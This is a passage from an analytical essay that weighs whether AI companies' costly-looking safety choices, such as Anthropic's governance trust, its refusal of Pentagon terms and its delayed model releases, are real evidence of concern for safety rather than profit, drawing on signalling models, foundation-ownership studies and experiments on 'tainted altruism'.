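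Shareholders face a more definite cost from Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares into the fund, about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. If Anthropic gives them all away, other shareholders will own about 5% less of the company than they otherwise would. That gift would be weak evidence of concern about AI safety, for the same reason the founders' pledges are.

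### What a company gains from limiting its shareholders

The founders benefit most obviously. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that their extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure. With 50.1% of the general vote and a friendly trust, they don't need to fear a hostile takeover or an activist investor. OpenAI's structure gave similar protection in February 2025, when its board rejected a Musk-led group's $97.4 billion bid for control of the nonprofit's assets.

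Founders with no interest in safety want this protection too. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Anthropic's founders could therefore expect to keep control without scaring investors away. The figures don't show that founders' control improves performance, because investors may accept weaker voting rights from the most promising companies.

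Trusts like Anthropic's are much less common than founders' stakes like the one its founders hold. The trust could help the company attract customers and recruits who worry that shareholders will eventually push it to act recklessly. Nobody has published a good measure of that benefit in AI. The closest evidence comes from Denmark, where charitable foundations control some of the largest companies, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk.

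*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen performed at least as well as others. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and colleagues, found that such companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017), by Christa Børsting and Thomsen, found that they also have better reputations, pay more and keep their employees longer. If Anthropic's trust had similar effects, it would benefit the company.

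However, foundations did not acquire these companies at random. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and they may already have managed it patiently and treated its staff well. Weak companies are less likely to be given to a foundation or to remain under its ownership. The good results could therefore come more from the companies and their founders than from foundation ownership.

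The Danish foundations also rarely have to choose between their purpose and profit. A foundation that pays for medical research out of Novo Nordisk's dividends wants the company to earn more. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen sharply, its foundation moved to replace much of the company's board to speed up the recovery. Fried and Reiter distinguish owners like this foundation, and the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, from Anthropic's trustees, whose mission could require the company to earn less. The Danish evidence shows that a company can prosper when ordinary shareholders don't control it, but it is much weaker evidence of how a company would fare if its controllers told it to give up its main product.

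### Limits that are too weak or too strong

Critics doubted the trust's power well before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement, so the criticism that its terms were secret no longer applies. But there is no public case of the trustees forcing a decision on Anthropic's managers.

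People other than shareholders might also resist a pause. Anthropic's contracts, mainly for computing power, require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, or about $17 billion every 90 days, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue. Some of Google's funding also depends on revenue targets, according to Rijo. A board that wanted a long delay would have to consider these bills even if no shareholder could vote against the delay. Money from the listing would help, which is one way raising capital can make restraint easier. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to plan for a 90-day delay before each launch.

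Formal powers can also fail in practice, as when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but he returned. The Harvard Law Review's survey *Artificial Intelligence* attributes his return to Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier, and to a workforce nobody could replace. It concludes that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. They think the directors did too much, because the directors nearly wiped out the investors and many safety-minded researchers later left the company. Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the companies agreed that independent directors would protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. The dispute cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value.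 In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

These are only two cases, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of them. They still support a reasonable reply to the critics, that no commitment can be absolute. Trustees can be wrong, and a company that nobody could rescue from a foolish board would be dangerous as well as hard to finance, so some kind of override is sensible. But the founders and employees are among the people the trust might need to restrain, so giving them the override weakens the trust more than giving it to a court or a public official would.

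### When a structure is evidence of motive

Adopting a governance structure is evidence about the people who adopt it only to the extent that the structure could force a loss they wouldn't choose. A trust that favours delaying a model can force such a loss only when managers want to go ahead and can't overrule it. If they would have delayed the model anyway, the trust changes nothing, and the delay is evidence about the managers.

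Suppose there is a 5% chance that the trust's directors would make Anthropic give up $300 billion of value that its managers wanted to keep. The structure's expected cost is then $15 billion. If the founders and employees would overrule the trust nine times out of ten, the expected cost falls to $1.5 billion. If the structure also brings in $5 billion through easier hiring, customer confidence and the founders' security, a company that cares only about profit would adopt it only with the override.

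By this measure, the original trust may have been better evidence of motive than the current one. In 2023 the founders had no 50.1% vote and probably needed outside investors' help to dismiss the trustees, so they were exposing themselves to a body they might not have been able to control. They kept the trust when they listed the company, which counts in their favour, but they also gained more power over the trust. Dropping it would have been awkward anyway, because converting its share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent.

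| Ledger | Anthropic's trust and benefit-corporation status | OpenAI's foundation control after 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost | Possibly a lower share price, by an amount nobody can measure, and a small chance that the trust forces a large loss | Possible delays to releases, and the risk that officials enforce the safety terms; the removal of the caps ended the limit that investors most disliked |
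| Private returns | Brand, recruitment and enterprise trust; with the founders' share, protection from takeover and shareholder pressure | Approval from two attorneys general, access to SoftBank's full investment, protection from takeover |
| What was foreseeable | In 2023, some difficulty with investors; by 2026, that they would buy shares without control | That investors would pay much more once the caps had gone, and that officials would resist ending the nonprofit's control |
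| What a purely profit-seeking company would have done | Probably taken the founders' votes and the benefit-corporation status, but perhaps not an independent trust. Moderate evidence for the original trust, weaker with the override in insiders' hands | The same, since it had little legal choice. Very weak evidence of motive |

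## Which sacrifices still say something about motive

Most of the companies' sacrifices look less revealing once an observer has counted the returns, though some lose much more than others.

| Case | Gross cost, as it looked at the time | Main private returns | Could the company count on them? | What comparable companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's seat belt | Small for the patent, larger for fitting belts as standard | Brand | Partly | Ford sold belts as an option |
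| Apple's privacy measures | Small for the tracking prompt, uncertain for the locked phone | Brand, harm to rivals | Mostly | Hard to compare, since Google and Meta live on advertising |
| Withheld models | Small to moderate | Better products, less legal risk, publicity | Mostly; not publicity in 2022 | Mixed |
| Ownership rule | About 5% of sales | Protection from copying, standing in Washington | Partly | OpenAI apparently kept its old rules |
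| Pentagon refusal | A $200 million contract and a risk of losing billions | Brand, new users | Hardly | OpenAI signed |
| Regulation and slowdown | Small, plus political hostility | Brand, regulatory position | Partly | Most opposed SB 1047; several leaders backed a slowdown |
| Precautions that affect business customers | Unknown, perhaps hundreds of millions | Security, enterprise trust | Mostly | Little public evidence |
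| Recruitment and pledges | Safety measures staff expect; gifts still mostly revocable | Recruitment, status | Mostly | Meta and OpenAI offered more cash |
| Limits on shareholders | A discount nobody can measure | Founders' control, brand | Mostly by 2026 | xAI dropped its benefit status; OpenAI kept its foundation in charge under legal pressure |

Every company got something back, usually including a better reputation. A sacrifice is better evidence of motive when the company couldn't count on a return and a comparable company chose differently. Only the Pentagon refusal clearly meets both conditions. The delay of the first Claude may have looked like a loss of only tens of millions of dollars, but it is stronger evidence than the founders' pledges, which involve by far the largest sum and so far show little about motive.

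### Why rewards and publicity dilute a good deed

Observers infer motives from acts, and people who know this take it into account when they decide how to act. Bénabou and Tirole put both halves of this into one model. In slightly different notation from theirs, each person chooses how much to contribute, *a*, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

(*v* + *my*)*a* − *C*(*a*) + *s*·E[*v* | *a*, *y*] − *t*·E[*m* | *a*, *y*]

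Here *v* is how much the person values doing good, *m* is how much they value money, and *y* is the reward for each unit contributed. The first part is the satisfaction of contributing plus the value of the payment, and *C*(*a*) is the cost. The term E[*v* | *a*, *y*] is observers' average estimate of the person's generosity after seeing the contribution and the reward, and E[*m* | *a*, *y*] is their average estimate of the person's greed. The weights *s* and *t* measure how much the person wants to look generous and to avoid looking greedy.

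Observers see only the contribution *a*, so Bénabou and Tirole calculate how much of it observers should credit to generosity. Suppose people vary as much in greed as in generosity, the two traits are unrelated, and everyone cares equally about their image. When someone contributes more than expected, observers should then attribute a fraction 1/(1 + *y*²) of the excess to generosity, where *y* is the reward. They should attribute all of it to generosity when there is no reward, half when the reward is 1, and a fifth when it is 2.

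A reward obscures people's motives only because they differ in how much they want it. If everyone valued money equally, observers could subtract its effect and still give full credit. Companies probably differ less than people do in their desire for money, but they differ in how much they expect an act to earn. Outsiders can't see those expectations, so a reward obscures a company's motives in much the same way.

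Publicity has a similar effect when people differ in how much they care about their image. In the model, once publicity is high, multiplying it by eight only doubles the average reputational incentive, because observers give each act a quarter as much weight as before.

Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed when the programme offered no payment, 30% when it offered about $7, and 53% when they could pass the $7 to a cancer charity. Men responded much less. Bénabou and Tirole explain this by saying that the women cared more about being seen, or seeing themselves, as compassionate. That is a guess about the women's motives, but the charity option suggests that a company could make a sacrifice more convincing by giving away whatever the sacrifice earned. No company clearly did so in any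 of the nine cases.

### When the return depends on being believed

The basic model of cost *C*, private return *B* and value of safety *v* treated *B* as fixed. But customers, recruits and officials who want a sincere company will reward an act more if they think it is sincere. *B* then depends on whether observers think the act is sincere, which is what they are trying to infer from *B*.

Let an act cost 200. Half of all companies value the resulting safety at 50, and the other half don't value it at all. Any company that acts gets an ordinary return of 80, perhaps from better security, and up to 160 more from its reputation. If observers put the probability that such a company is sincere at *p*, then

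*B* = 80 + 160*p*.

If observers are certain that a company that acts is sincere, *p* is 1 and *B* is 240. That is more than the cost, so insincere companies act too. If they all do, *p* falls to 0.5 and *B* to 160, which is less than the cost. Insincere companies would then rather stop, which would make the act convincing again. The equilibrium is where an insincere company just breaks even, at *B* = 200 and *p* = 0.75. For observers' 75% belief to be correct, one in three insincere companies must act. In a thousand companies, 500 sincere ones and about 167 insincere ones would act, and 500 out of 667 is 75%.

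If the most a company can earn from its reputation rises from 160 to 240, insincere companies break even at *p* = 0.5. They can then all act without losing money, so the audience learns nothing from the act. If the maximum falls to 120, insincere companies can't gain even when the audience fully believes they are sincere, and only sincere companies have a reason to act. An audience can therefore learn less from an act of a given cost when it will pay more for sincerity.

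Distrust can also sustain itself. If observers assume that every company that acts is faking, *B* is only 80. A sincere company would be 70 worse off by acting, even counting the value of 50 it places on safety, so it doesn't act. The observers then never see the behaviour that might have changed their minds.

Outside checks can break the circle. With the original numbers, an insincere company might face a 50% chance of being exposed before it earns anything from its reputation. It would then expect 80 + 80 = 160, which is less than the cost, even if everyone fully believed it at the start. Sincere companies would still expect 240. This is a good reason to want auditors and employees who can speak freely, since they make the same public act more informative.

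### What the company could have expected

Bénabou and Tirole's equation suggests that an act gives the strongest evidence about *v* when the other returns were small, or when observers can estimate them well enough to subtract them.

One test is therefore whether the return was unforeseeable, or at least unlikely, when the company decided. The Pentagon refusal passes, because Anthropic had little reason to expect a surge of new users or to count on a court's protection. Apple's tracking prompt fails, because publishers had complained six months before the launch about the burden on them. But an unlikely return can still motivate a company if it is large enough, since a 10% chance of earning $5 billion is worth $500 million to a company that can afford to lose. Each success also makes the test harder to pass. Any developer that refuses a similar demand in future will know that Claude's downloads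 rose, so its refusal will be somewhat weaker evidence about its motive.

Observers should treat foreseeable costs the same way. Zhou points to a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that new American rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China. If Anthropic expected such rules when it cut off Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, it was giving up only the sales it could have made before the rules took effect. If they took effect two years later, the loss would be about $500 million at the 2025 rate. The warning dates from October 2026, though, so it is weak evidence of what the company expected a year earlier.

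### Whether anybody was watching

A company should gain less reputational benefit from a sacrifice it doesn't publicise. Anthropic kept quiet about the first Claude's delay for most of a year, so that delay should have brought it less of this benefit. By contrast, Amodei announced the training delay of November 2026 in an essay of more than 4,000 words, 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He said that no specific incident had prompted it, which makes the delay look less like damage control but doesn't reduce the publicity.

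A company can still reveal the act later, as Anthropic did. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) show in *The signal-burying game can explain why we obscure positive traits and good deeds* that hiding a good deed can benefit a company even if it never reveals the deed itself. In their model, a sender can advertise a good deed or bury it. A buried deed may never be discovered, but anyone who does discover it also learns that the sender hid it. Some of the audience is easily impressed, while a more selective part respects only people who don't advertise.

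Suppose selective observers make up 20% of a company's audience, and the company values each one's approval at 10 and everyone else's at 1. Advertising a deed wins over only the easily impressed 80%, for an average return of 0.8. If people discover a hidden deed 60% of the time, hiding it returns 0.6 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), or 1.68, so the company does better by hiding it. If a selective observer's approval is worth only 2, hiding returns 0.72 and advertising is better. Hiding is informative only if less admirable senders prefer to advertise, either because they value the selective audience less or because people are less likely to discover what they hid.

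Anthropic was in something like this position in 2022. It had no product for the public to buy, but it wanted to hire from a small community of people who worried about AI and could easily have heard about the delay from friends. Keeping the delay secret therefore removed most of its benefit with customers, but perhaps little of its benefit for recruitment. The delay is still decent evidence about motive, because a company hoping mainly to impress recruits could have done so while giving up less.

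### Who paid, and whether they could take it back

A sacrifice is also better evidence of motive when the people who chose it bear a personal loss. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to bear one when he left OpenAI, but he was not running the company. The people who do run the companies seldom lose much personally. When Anthropic gives up $1 billion, each founder loses less than 0.1% of their own stake. The founders would lose much more by fulfilling their pledges, but the pledges are not yet strong evidence because the founders can still withdraw them.

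A personal sacrifice also reveals only the motives of the person who makes it. Anthropic's founders might run the company for profit or with great care, whether they give away everything they have promised or keep every share.

A sacrifice is also weaker evidence of motive if the company can easily undo it. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which sets out how its precautions should keep up with its models' abilities. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* explains that the new version replaced a commitment that could have stopped a release with goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The original promise fails this test, since Anthropic withdrew it just when keeping it might have become expensive.

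The Pentagon refusal passes this test. According to the dates in Bot Mutiny, Hegseth made a formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March, the same day the Pentagon's negotiator wrote that the two sides were very close. Agreement was still possible, but Anthropic could no longer avoid the punishment just by changing its mind.

Breaking a reversible promise doesn't prove bad motives, because a company that sincerely cares about safety may also have reason to break it. Kaplan argued that one developer pausing while the rest race ahead doesn't make the world safer, and a company that believed this would drop the promise whatever it thought about profit. Ortutay also quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. That promise requires nothing of Anthropic unless its own opinion changes, so it would be hard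 for an outsider to show that Anthropic had broken it.

### How far the caution went, and who gained

Even a company with no interest in safety takes some precautions, because accidents are expensive. Only the precautions that cost the company more than they save are evidence of a motive other than profit. Suppose a delay costs $100 million a week, and catching faults is worth $150 million to the company in the first week, $110 million in the second, $60 million in the third and $30 million in the fourth. A company that cares only about profit stops after two weeks. One that waits three weeks still makes money overall, since it spends $300 million and gets back $320 million, but it loses $40 million in the third week and must have some other reason to wait.

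A profitable precaution can still reveal something about a company's motive. When the company can choose how much to do, observers should compare its choice with the most profitable amount. Comparing total cost with total return is right for a choice between acting and doing nothing.

The ownership rule passes only modestly, because Anthropic turned away carmakers and shops as well as AI developers. The restricted release of Mythos does worse because it ended after nine weeks, before Anthropic had the safeguards it had said a general release would require. But outsiders usually can't see how the return on a sacrifice changes from week to week, and a rule that is broader than necessary may just be simpler to enforce.

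Amodei's stated beliefs make this test more demanding. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that should make sacrifices far past the point where they are profitable whenever doing so would noticeably reduce the danger. Going only slightly past that point fits mild concern better than the concern he describes, unless one company acting alone can hardly change the odds. He thinks a single company's influence is limited, and he may be right.

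The last test is whether the benefits went to rivals or the public instead of the company. Volvo's patent waiver protected people who drove other companies' cars. Anthropic's support for chip controls fails this test because it made computing power scarcer for Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But a company may give up little by helping rivals, as Volvo probably did, and those rivals may be useful to it. Anthropic used Mythos to help Amazon, Google and Microsoft find flaws, but these competitors also sell Claude and own part of Anthropic.

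### If it paid, why did rivals not do it?

Defenders of a costly act often point out that competitors who wanted money just as much didn't copy it. If caution were so profitable, they argue, OpenAI would have refused the Pentagon's terms too. This argument is useful because it doesn't require anyone to estimate the return. It is also stronger than it looks in one respect, because competitors' choices show what informed people expected, even when those people were wrong. After Ford's 1956 campaign, much of the car industry underestimated how well safety would sell, so Volvo could hardly have been certain of a large reward.

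The usual reply is that there may be room for only one safe company. Suppose customers who prefer a careful supplier are worth $300 million a year in profit before paying for the necessary precautions, which cost $200 million. The first company to win those customers gains $100 million. If a second company takes half of them, each company earns only $150 million before paying for precautions and so loses $50 million. The second company therefore has good reason to stay out, and the first may still have acted purely for profit.

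That reply works best for returns that come from being different. Anthropic's refusal attracted users partly because OpenAI had signed. If both had refused, users would have had no reason to switch. But the Pentagon would also have had fewer other suppliers, so a joint refusal might have hurt each company less.

Some sacrifices benefit a company even if its competitors make them too. Protection from copying is valuable to OpenAI whether or not Anthropic has it, and Chinese developers have distilled OpenAI's models too. If a ban on Chinese-owned customers paid for itself by preventing distillation, OpenAI should have wanted one. OpenAI apparently chose not to adopt one, which suggests that this protection alone wasn't worth the lost sales, although OpenAI may have had more such customers to lose than Anthropic did.

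Reputation doesn't always favour the first company either. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who contribute earn honour, and those who don't may suffer stigma. Suppose companies' concern for safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only the most concerned tenth make a sacrifice, their average concern is 0.95 and the others' is 0.45. If the most concerned nine-tenths do, the averages are 0.55 and 0.05. The gap is 0.5 both times, so a late joiner gains as much as an early one, but by avoiding stigma instead of earning honour. Other distributions give other results, but a reputation for safety doesn't always benefit only one company.

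Dubach argues that competitors become less inclined to copy Anthropic's safety practices as it becomes a more credible rival. The opposite seems at least as likely, since companies tend to study whatever a successful competitor does. If other developers adopt Anthropic's more expensive practices over the next few years without a law or a scandal forcing them to, that will suggest the practices were good business.

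### A ranking

The table ranks the nine cases by the most revealing act in each. An observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company valued something besides profit and power. The middle column gives a reasonable range for that probability after the observer sees the act. These ranges are subjective judgements, and the last three cases are too close to rank against each other.

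| Most revealing act in each case | Probability after the act | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the Pentagon's terms | 75–90% | How quickly Anthropic expected courts to help, and how much it feared the damage from giving in |
| Quiet delay of the first Claude | 60–80% | What an early launch seemed to be worth, and whether the model was ready to sell |
| Data retention on Fable, as first imposed | 60–75% | Whether Anthropic foresaw how many customers would object |
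| The original trust of 2023 | 55–75% | Whether it could ever have forced a loss on the founders |
| Ownership rule | 55–70% | How much of the lost revenue came from AI developers |
| Anthropic's steps of November 2026 | 55–70% | Whether they last, and how much they cost |
| Volvo's standard belts | 50–65% | Whether buyers paid for them |
| Apple's refusal to unlock the phone | 50–65% | How much Apple feared later demands |
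| Hiring people likely to denounce the company | 50–65% | Whether equally able people were available |

Among OpenAI's sacrifices, the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence about motive, roughly as strong as the ownership rule. GPT-2, the tracking prompt and the conditional offers to slow down should barely change an observer's view of the company's motives.

These figures shouldn't be combined as if they were independent. Five independent acts, each twice as likely from a company that values safety as from one that doesn't, would raise the probability that a company values safety from 50% to 97%. But the estimates for Anthropic share an assumption about how much customers and recruits reward caution. If outsiders have underestimated that reward, most of these acts are weaker evidence than they seem. The list also leaves out decisions that point the other way, such as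 dropping the commitment in the scaling policy and releasing Fable before the safeguards were ready.

The ranking changes if the question is whether a company cared about AI safety in particular. The Pentagon refusal drops below the first Claude's delay, because a belief in civil liberties explains half of the refusal. The ownership rule also drops, because fear of China explains it about as well as concern for AI safety does. The delay and the original data retention rule then rank highest, and neither justifies much more than 70% confidence that the company cared about AI safety.

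## Mixed motives and the cynical reading that no evidence can refute

A committed cynic would reject this ranking without accusing anybody of lying. In the strongest version of the cynical reading, many people at AI companies, perhaps including the leaders, sincerely care about safety, but the company drops any precaution that would take away real power or slow its progress. The staff then find a reason why dropping it was the responsible choice, or they leave.

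This version explains things that a simple accusation of marketing doesn't. For example, Anthropic interviews its models before retiring them, which is hard to explain as a way to make money. The cynic can answer that nobody in the company has a reason to stop the interviews because they cost so little. AI companies have been worse at keeping more expensive promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superintelligence. The team reportedly never received it, and OpenAI dissolved it the following year. Anthropic's loosening of its scaling policy fits the same pattern.

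People who do safety work inside these companies can fairly reply that their work can still be valuable when it requires little sacrifice from the company. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing power and gives 5% of it, worth $500 million, to safety researchers. That is enough for a great deal of research, and the other teams lose only their least important experiments. Delaying every release by 5% would bother the developer much more, because each step in building a model has to wait for the one before. A company and its safety researchers can therefore both gain from a deal that gives the researchers resources but doesn't delay releases.

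Critics object that such a deal improves the company's reputation without changing the dangerous part of its work. The strength of this objection depends on whether safety mainly needs research or time. Cheap safety work could be enough if a well-funded team can find a method for controlling advanced models, but not if developers need a year's pause to find one. Either way, the deal is weak evidence of the company's motives, because a profit-seeking company might accept it too.

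### A test set in advance

One critic who described this cynical model while the Pentagon dispute was undecided also explained what would count against it. The critic expected Anthropic to give in at once, give in when the government used the Defense Production Act, keep its limits on paper while officials slowly wore them down, or hold out until the government destroyed it. Two other outcomes would improve the critic's opinion. The Pentagon might accept the limits and leave them alone, or the partnership might end in a way that seriously harmed Anthropic, but the company would survive as a frontier developer.

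By December 2026, events most resembled the last of these. Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon had moved its classified work to other suppliers, and Anthropic was still a leading developer. None of the four expected outcomes had happened, although a later agreement on weaker terms could still bring one about.

It is less clear whether the refusal came "at great cost". The contract was small and the courts blocked most of the wider punishment, so Anthropic's actual losses probably don't meet the condition. The losses it risked probably do, and the risk is what matters for motive. The critic should therefore think somewhat better of Anthropic, though perhaps not much better of the industry.

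If the government had destroyed Anthropic for refusing, the refusal would have been excellent evidence that Anthropic cared about something besides power. The critic would have counted the destruction as support for the cynical model, on the grounds that only companies that put power first can stay at the frontier. But that is a claim about which companies survive, not about Anthropic's motives.

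### When every outcome confirms the theory

Another cynic suggested that the refusal was a bid for power. If Anthropic had given in to the government's threat, the government could have used it again. By resisting, Anthropic set a precedent that might help it escape public control later, when its systems are much more powerful. This is possible, though a company that mainly wanted control would probably have defended more than two limits.

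Each of these explanations could be right in a particular case, but if somebody uses all of them at once, nothing Anthropic does could count against the cynical reading. On that reading, if Anthropic accepts the Pentagon's terms, it is greedy, and if it refuses, it wants power. If a precaution makes money, the profit is proof that it was an investment, and if it loses money, it was an investment that failed or hasn't paid off yet.

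This kind of argument ignores that a theory can make refusal more likely only by making acceptance less likely. Suppose a cynic says that a power-seeking company would refuse the Pentagon 90% of the time, and so accept 10% of the time. If a company that cares about safety would accept 20% of the time, acceptance is twice as likely from the company that cares. An observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic cared about safety should then have become 67% confident if it had signed, but few cynics would have drawn that conclusion.

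The cynical reading resembles psychological egoism, the view that people can ultimately desire only their own good. One of the arguments for egoism that Feinberg (1978) examines in *Psychological Egoism* goes from the truism that everything I do comes from my own motives to the conclusion that all my motives are selfish. But whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, not on whose it is. Similarly, everything Anthropic chooses to do serves some goal of Anthropic's, but it doesn't follow that the goal is profit.

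Another argument is that people feel satisfied when they get what they want, so satisfaction must have been their goal. Feinberg answers with William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage. Likewise, a company may gain customers every time it takes a precaution, even if that isn't why it takes them.

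Feinberg also retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly stopped a coach to rescue some piglets from a swamp and then called the rescue selfish because he had only wanted peace of mind. Feinberg points out that saving them could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about them. Similarly, managers who keep a safety promise only to stop their researchers from resigning may be selfish, but their plan depends on the researchers caring about more than their own interests.

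Feinberg found the argument from self-deception harder to answer. People do hide selfish motives from themselves, so any apparently generous act might have one. He called it "not fallacious, but inconclusive", because showing that people often deceive themselves doesn't show that they always do. The New World Encyclopedia discusses a soldier who insists that an act of self-sacrifice was truly altruistic. An egoist who replies that any such soldier must be lying or self-deceived has made egoism impossible to disprove.

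There is more reason to be cynical about companies than about people. Investors can replace managers who lose money, and a company that keeps losing money eventually shrinks or closes. No comparable pressure makes every person selfish. It is therefore reasonable to start with a low opinion of companies' motives, as long as evidence can change it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an egoist could support the theory by showing that people soon stop caring about others once doing so no longer benefits them. The equivalent test for a company is whether it keeps a precaution after the private return disappears. Anthropic's scaling policy did badly on this test, because the company dropped its strictest commitment when competition made it expensive. Most of Anthropic's other precautions haven't faced the test yet.

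### The honest shopkeeper

Kant described the problem of mixed motives in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fixed price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Honesty is also good for business, so his customers can't tell from his prices whether he acts from duty. Kant thought that people can't be certain even of their own motives, because self-interest may influence them without their noticing.

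We can ask whether the shopkeeper would still be honest if honesty weren't profitable. The cost model makes this question more precise. In each row below, the act costs the company 100, and the company goes ahead because the private return and the value it places on safety total more than 100.

| What drives the decision | Private return | Value of safety | Would it act without the return? | Would it act without caring about safety? |
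|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both motives are necessary | 60 | 70 | No | No |
| Either motive is enough | 120 | 130 | Yes | Yes |
| The return is enough | 120 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Concern for safety is enough | 30 | 130 | Yes | No |

The company in the first row would not act without the return, yet safety contributes more to its decision than money does. A company that cared only about profit would not have acted, even with the return. Whether a company would have acted without the return is therefore too strict a test of whether it cares about safety, but it is a good test of whether the public can rely on the precaution after the return is gone, which is usually what a regulator needs to know.

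The companies in the second and third rows behave identically, even though one values safety more than four times as highly as the other. An outsider can tell them apart only if the return falls. Apple's tracking prompt probably belongs in one of these two rows. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon probably belongs in the first or last row, depending on how much the company feared that giving in would damage its reputation.

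The model also treats a company as having a single set of values. But founders, researchers, sales staff and investors want different things, and the company's conduct depends on who wins when they disagree. The strongest cynical reading is therefore that sincere employees, even if they are the majority, will lose the important arguments.

### Why people judge profitable good deeds harshly

People often think worse of someone who profits from doing good than of someone who simply pursues profit. Newman and Cain demonstrated this in four experiments in *Tainted Altruism* (2014). In the first, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace because he wanted to date her. They rated him as less moral when she worked at a homeless shelter than when she worked at a coffee shop, although he did a good job in both places. Participants who read both stories saw no clear moral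 difference, which suggests that people don't make the harsher judgement when they compare the two cases directly.

The second experiment showed that this attitude can be expensive. Its 93 participants chose between a fundraiser who took 5% of the proceeds and one who charged a small flat fee but usually raised less. Those who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 on average to avoid the fundraiser who took a share, compared with about $59,000 for those who imagined running a company.

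Newman and Cain think people compare a profitable good deed with a purely selfless one, but don't make that comparison when someone does no good. So in their third experiment, they reminded some participants that a shop owner who gave millions to charity for publicity could have spent the money on advertising instead. The reminder reversed the result. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues repeated this experiment with 501 Americans in *The tainted altruism effect* (2022) and found a larger effect. Their participants also thought the donor was more deceptive than the advertiser.

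*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) offers a deeper explanation, based on six experiments with 4,732 people. People reserve praise and trust for good deeds that require a sacrifice, and they treat anyone who claims this reward without making one as a cheat. If that is right, someone who openly admits the benefit should escape the penalty, as happened in the experiments in the table.

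| Experiment | Morality rating, profitable good deed | Morality rating, purely selfish act | After extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering for a date (Newman and Cain) | 4.75 | 5.62 | Not tested |
| Donating for publicity (Newman and Cain) | 5.70 | 6.34 | 6.53 and 5.49, after a reminder of the alternative |
| Donating for publicity (Alcala and colleagues) | 5.28 | 6.76 | 6.56 and 5.58, after the same reminder |
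| Volunteering for a date (Hafenbrädl) | 4.63 | 5.33 | 5.07 and 5.09, when he admitted his motive |
| Free medicine from a company that expects a profit (Hafenbrädl) | 6.32 | 7.45 | 7.99 for the good deed, when the owner told investors about the profit |

All ratings are on a nine-point scale, and the ratings of donations also include how much participants liked the donor.

These experiments help explain why the cynical reading is attractive. An observer who learns that a precaution was profitable may compare the company with an imaginary selfless one, though comparing it with a competitor that took no precaution would be more useful. But most participants knew from the story that the motive was selfish. Observers of an AI company have to infer the motive, and a private return is evidence that the act may not have been a sacrifice. The experiments are a reason to be less indignant about profitable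 safety measures, but such measures still don't prove good intentions.

They also suggest that AI companies would do better to be open about what they gain. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its emphasis on safety may attract customers. A public announcement that included this benefit would probably meet with less suspicion than one that mentioned only the sacrifice.

### The race to the top

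Anthropic's main defence is that it wants its safety measures to benefit it commercially. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially, in order to get companies to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". If careful developers went out of business, their competitors would learn not to be careful.

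Suppose a precaution costs one developer $200 million a year and brings in $250 million in extra profit. Three competitors copy it, so it now protects the users of four companies. If it had earned nothing, the competitors would probably have ignored it. A company that sincerely wanted others to copy its precautions would therefore look for profitable ones and publicise the profits. Evidence that such a company gains from its precautions is not evidence that it is insincere.

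Taking a profitable precaution doesn't show that a company is sincere, because a company that cared only about profit would do the same. A better sign is how the first company reacts when others copy it. Once all four companies offer the precaution, customers have less reason to prefer the first, and its extra profit may fall below $200 million. A company that wanted a safer industry would welcome the copying and assist it, for instance by publishing its methods, while one that wanted the advantage would try to keep those methods to itself.

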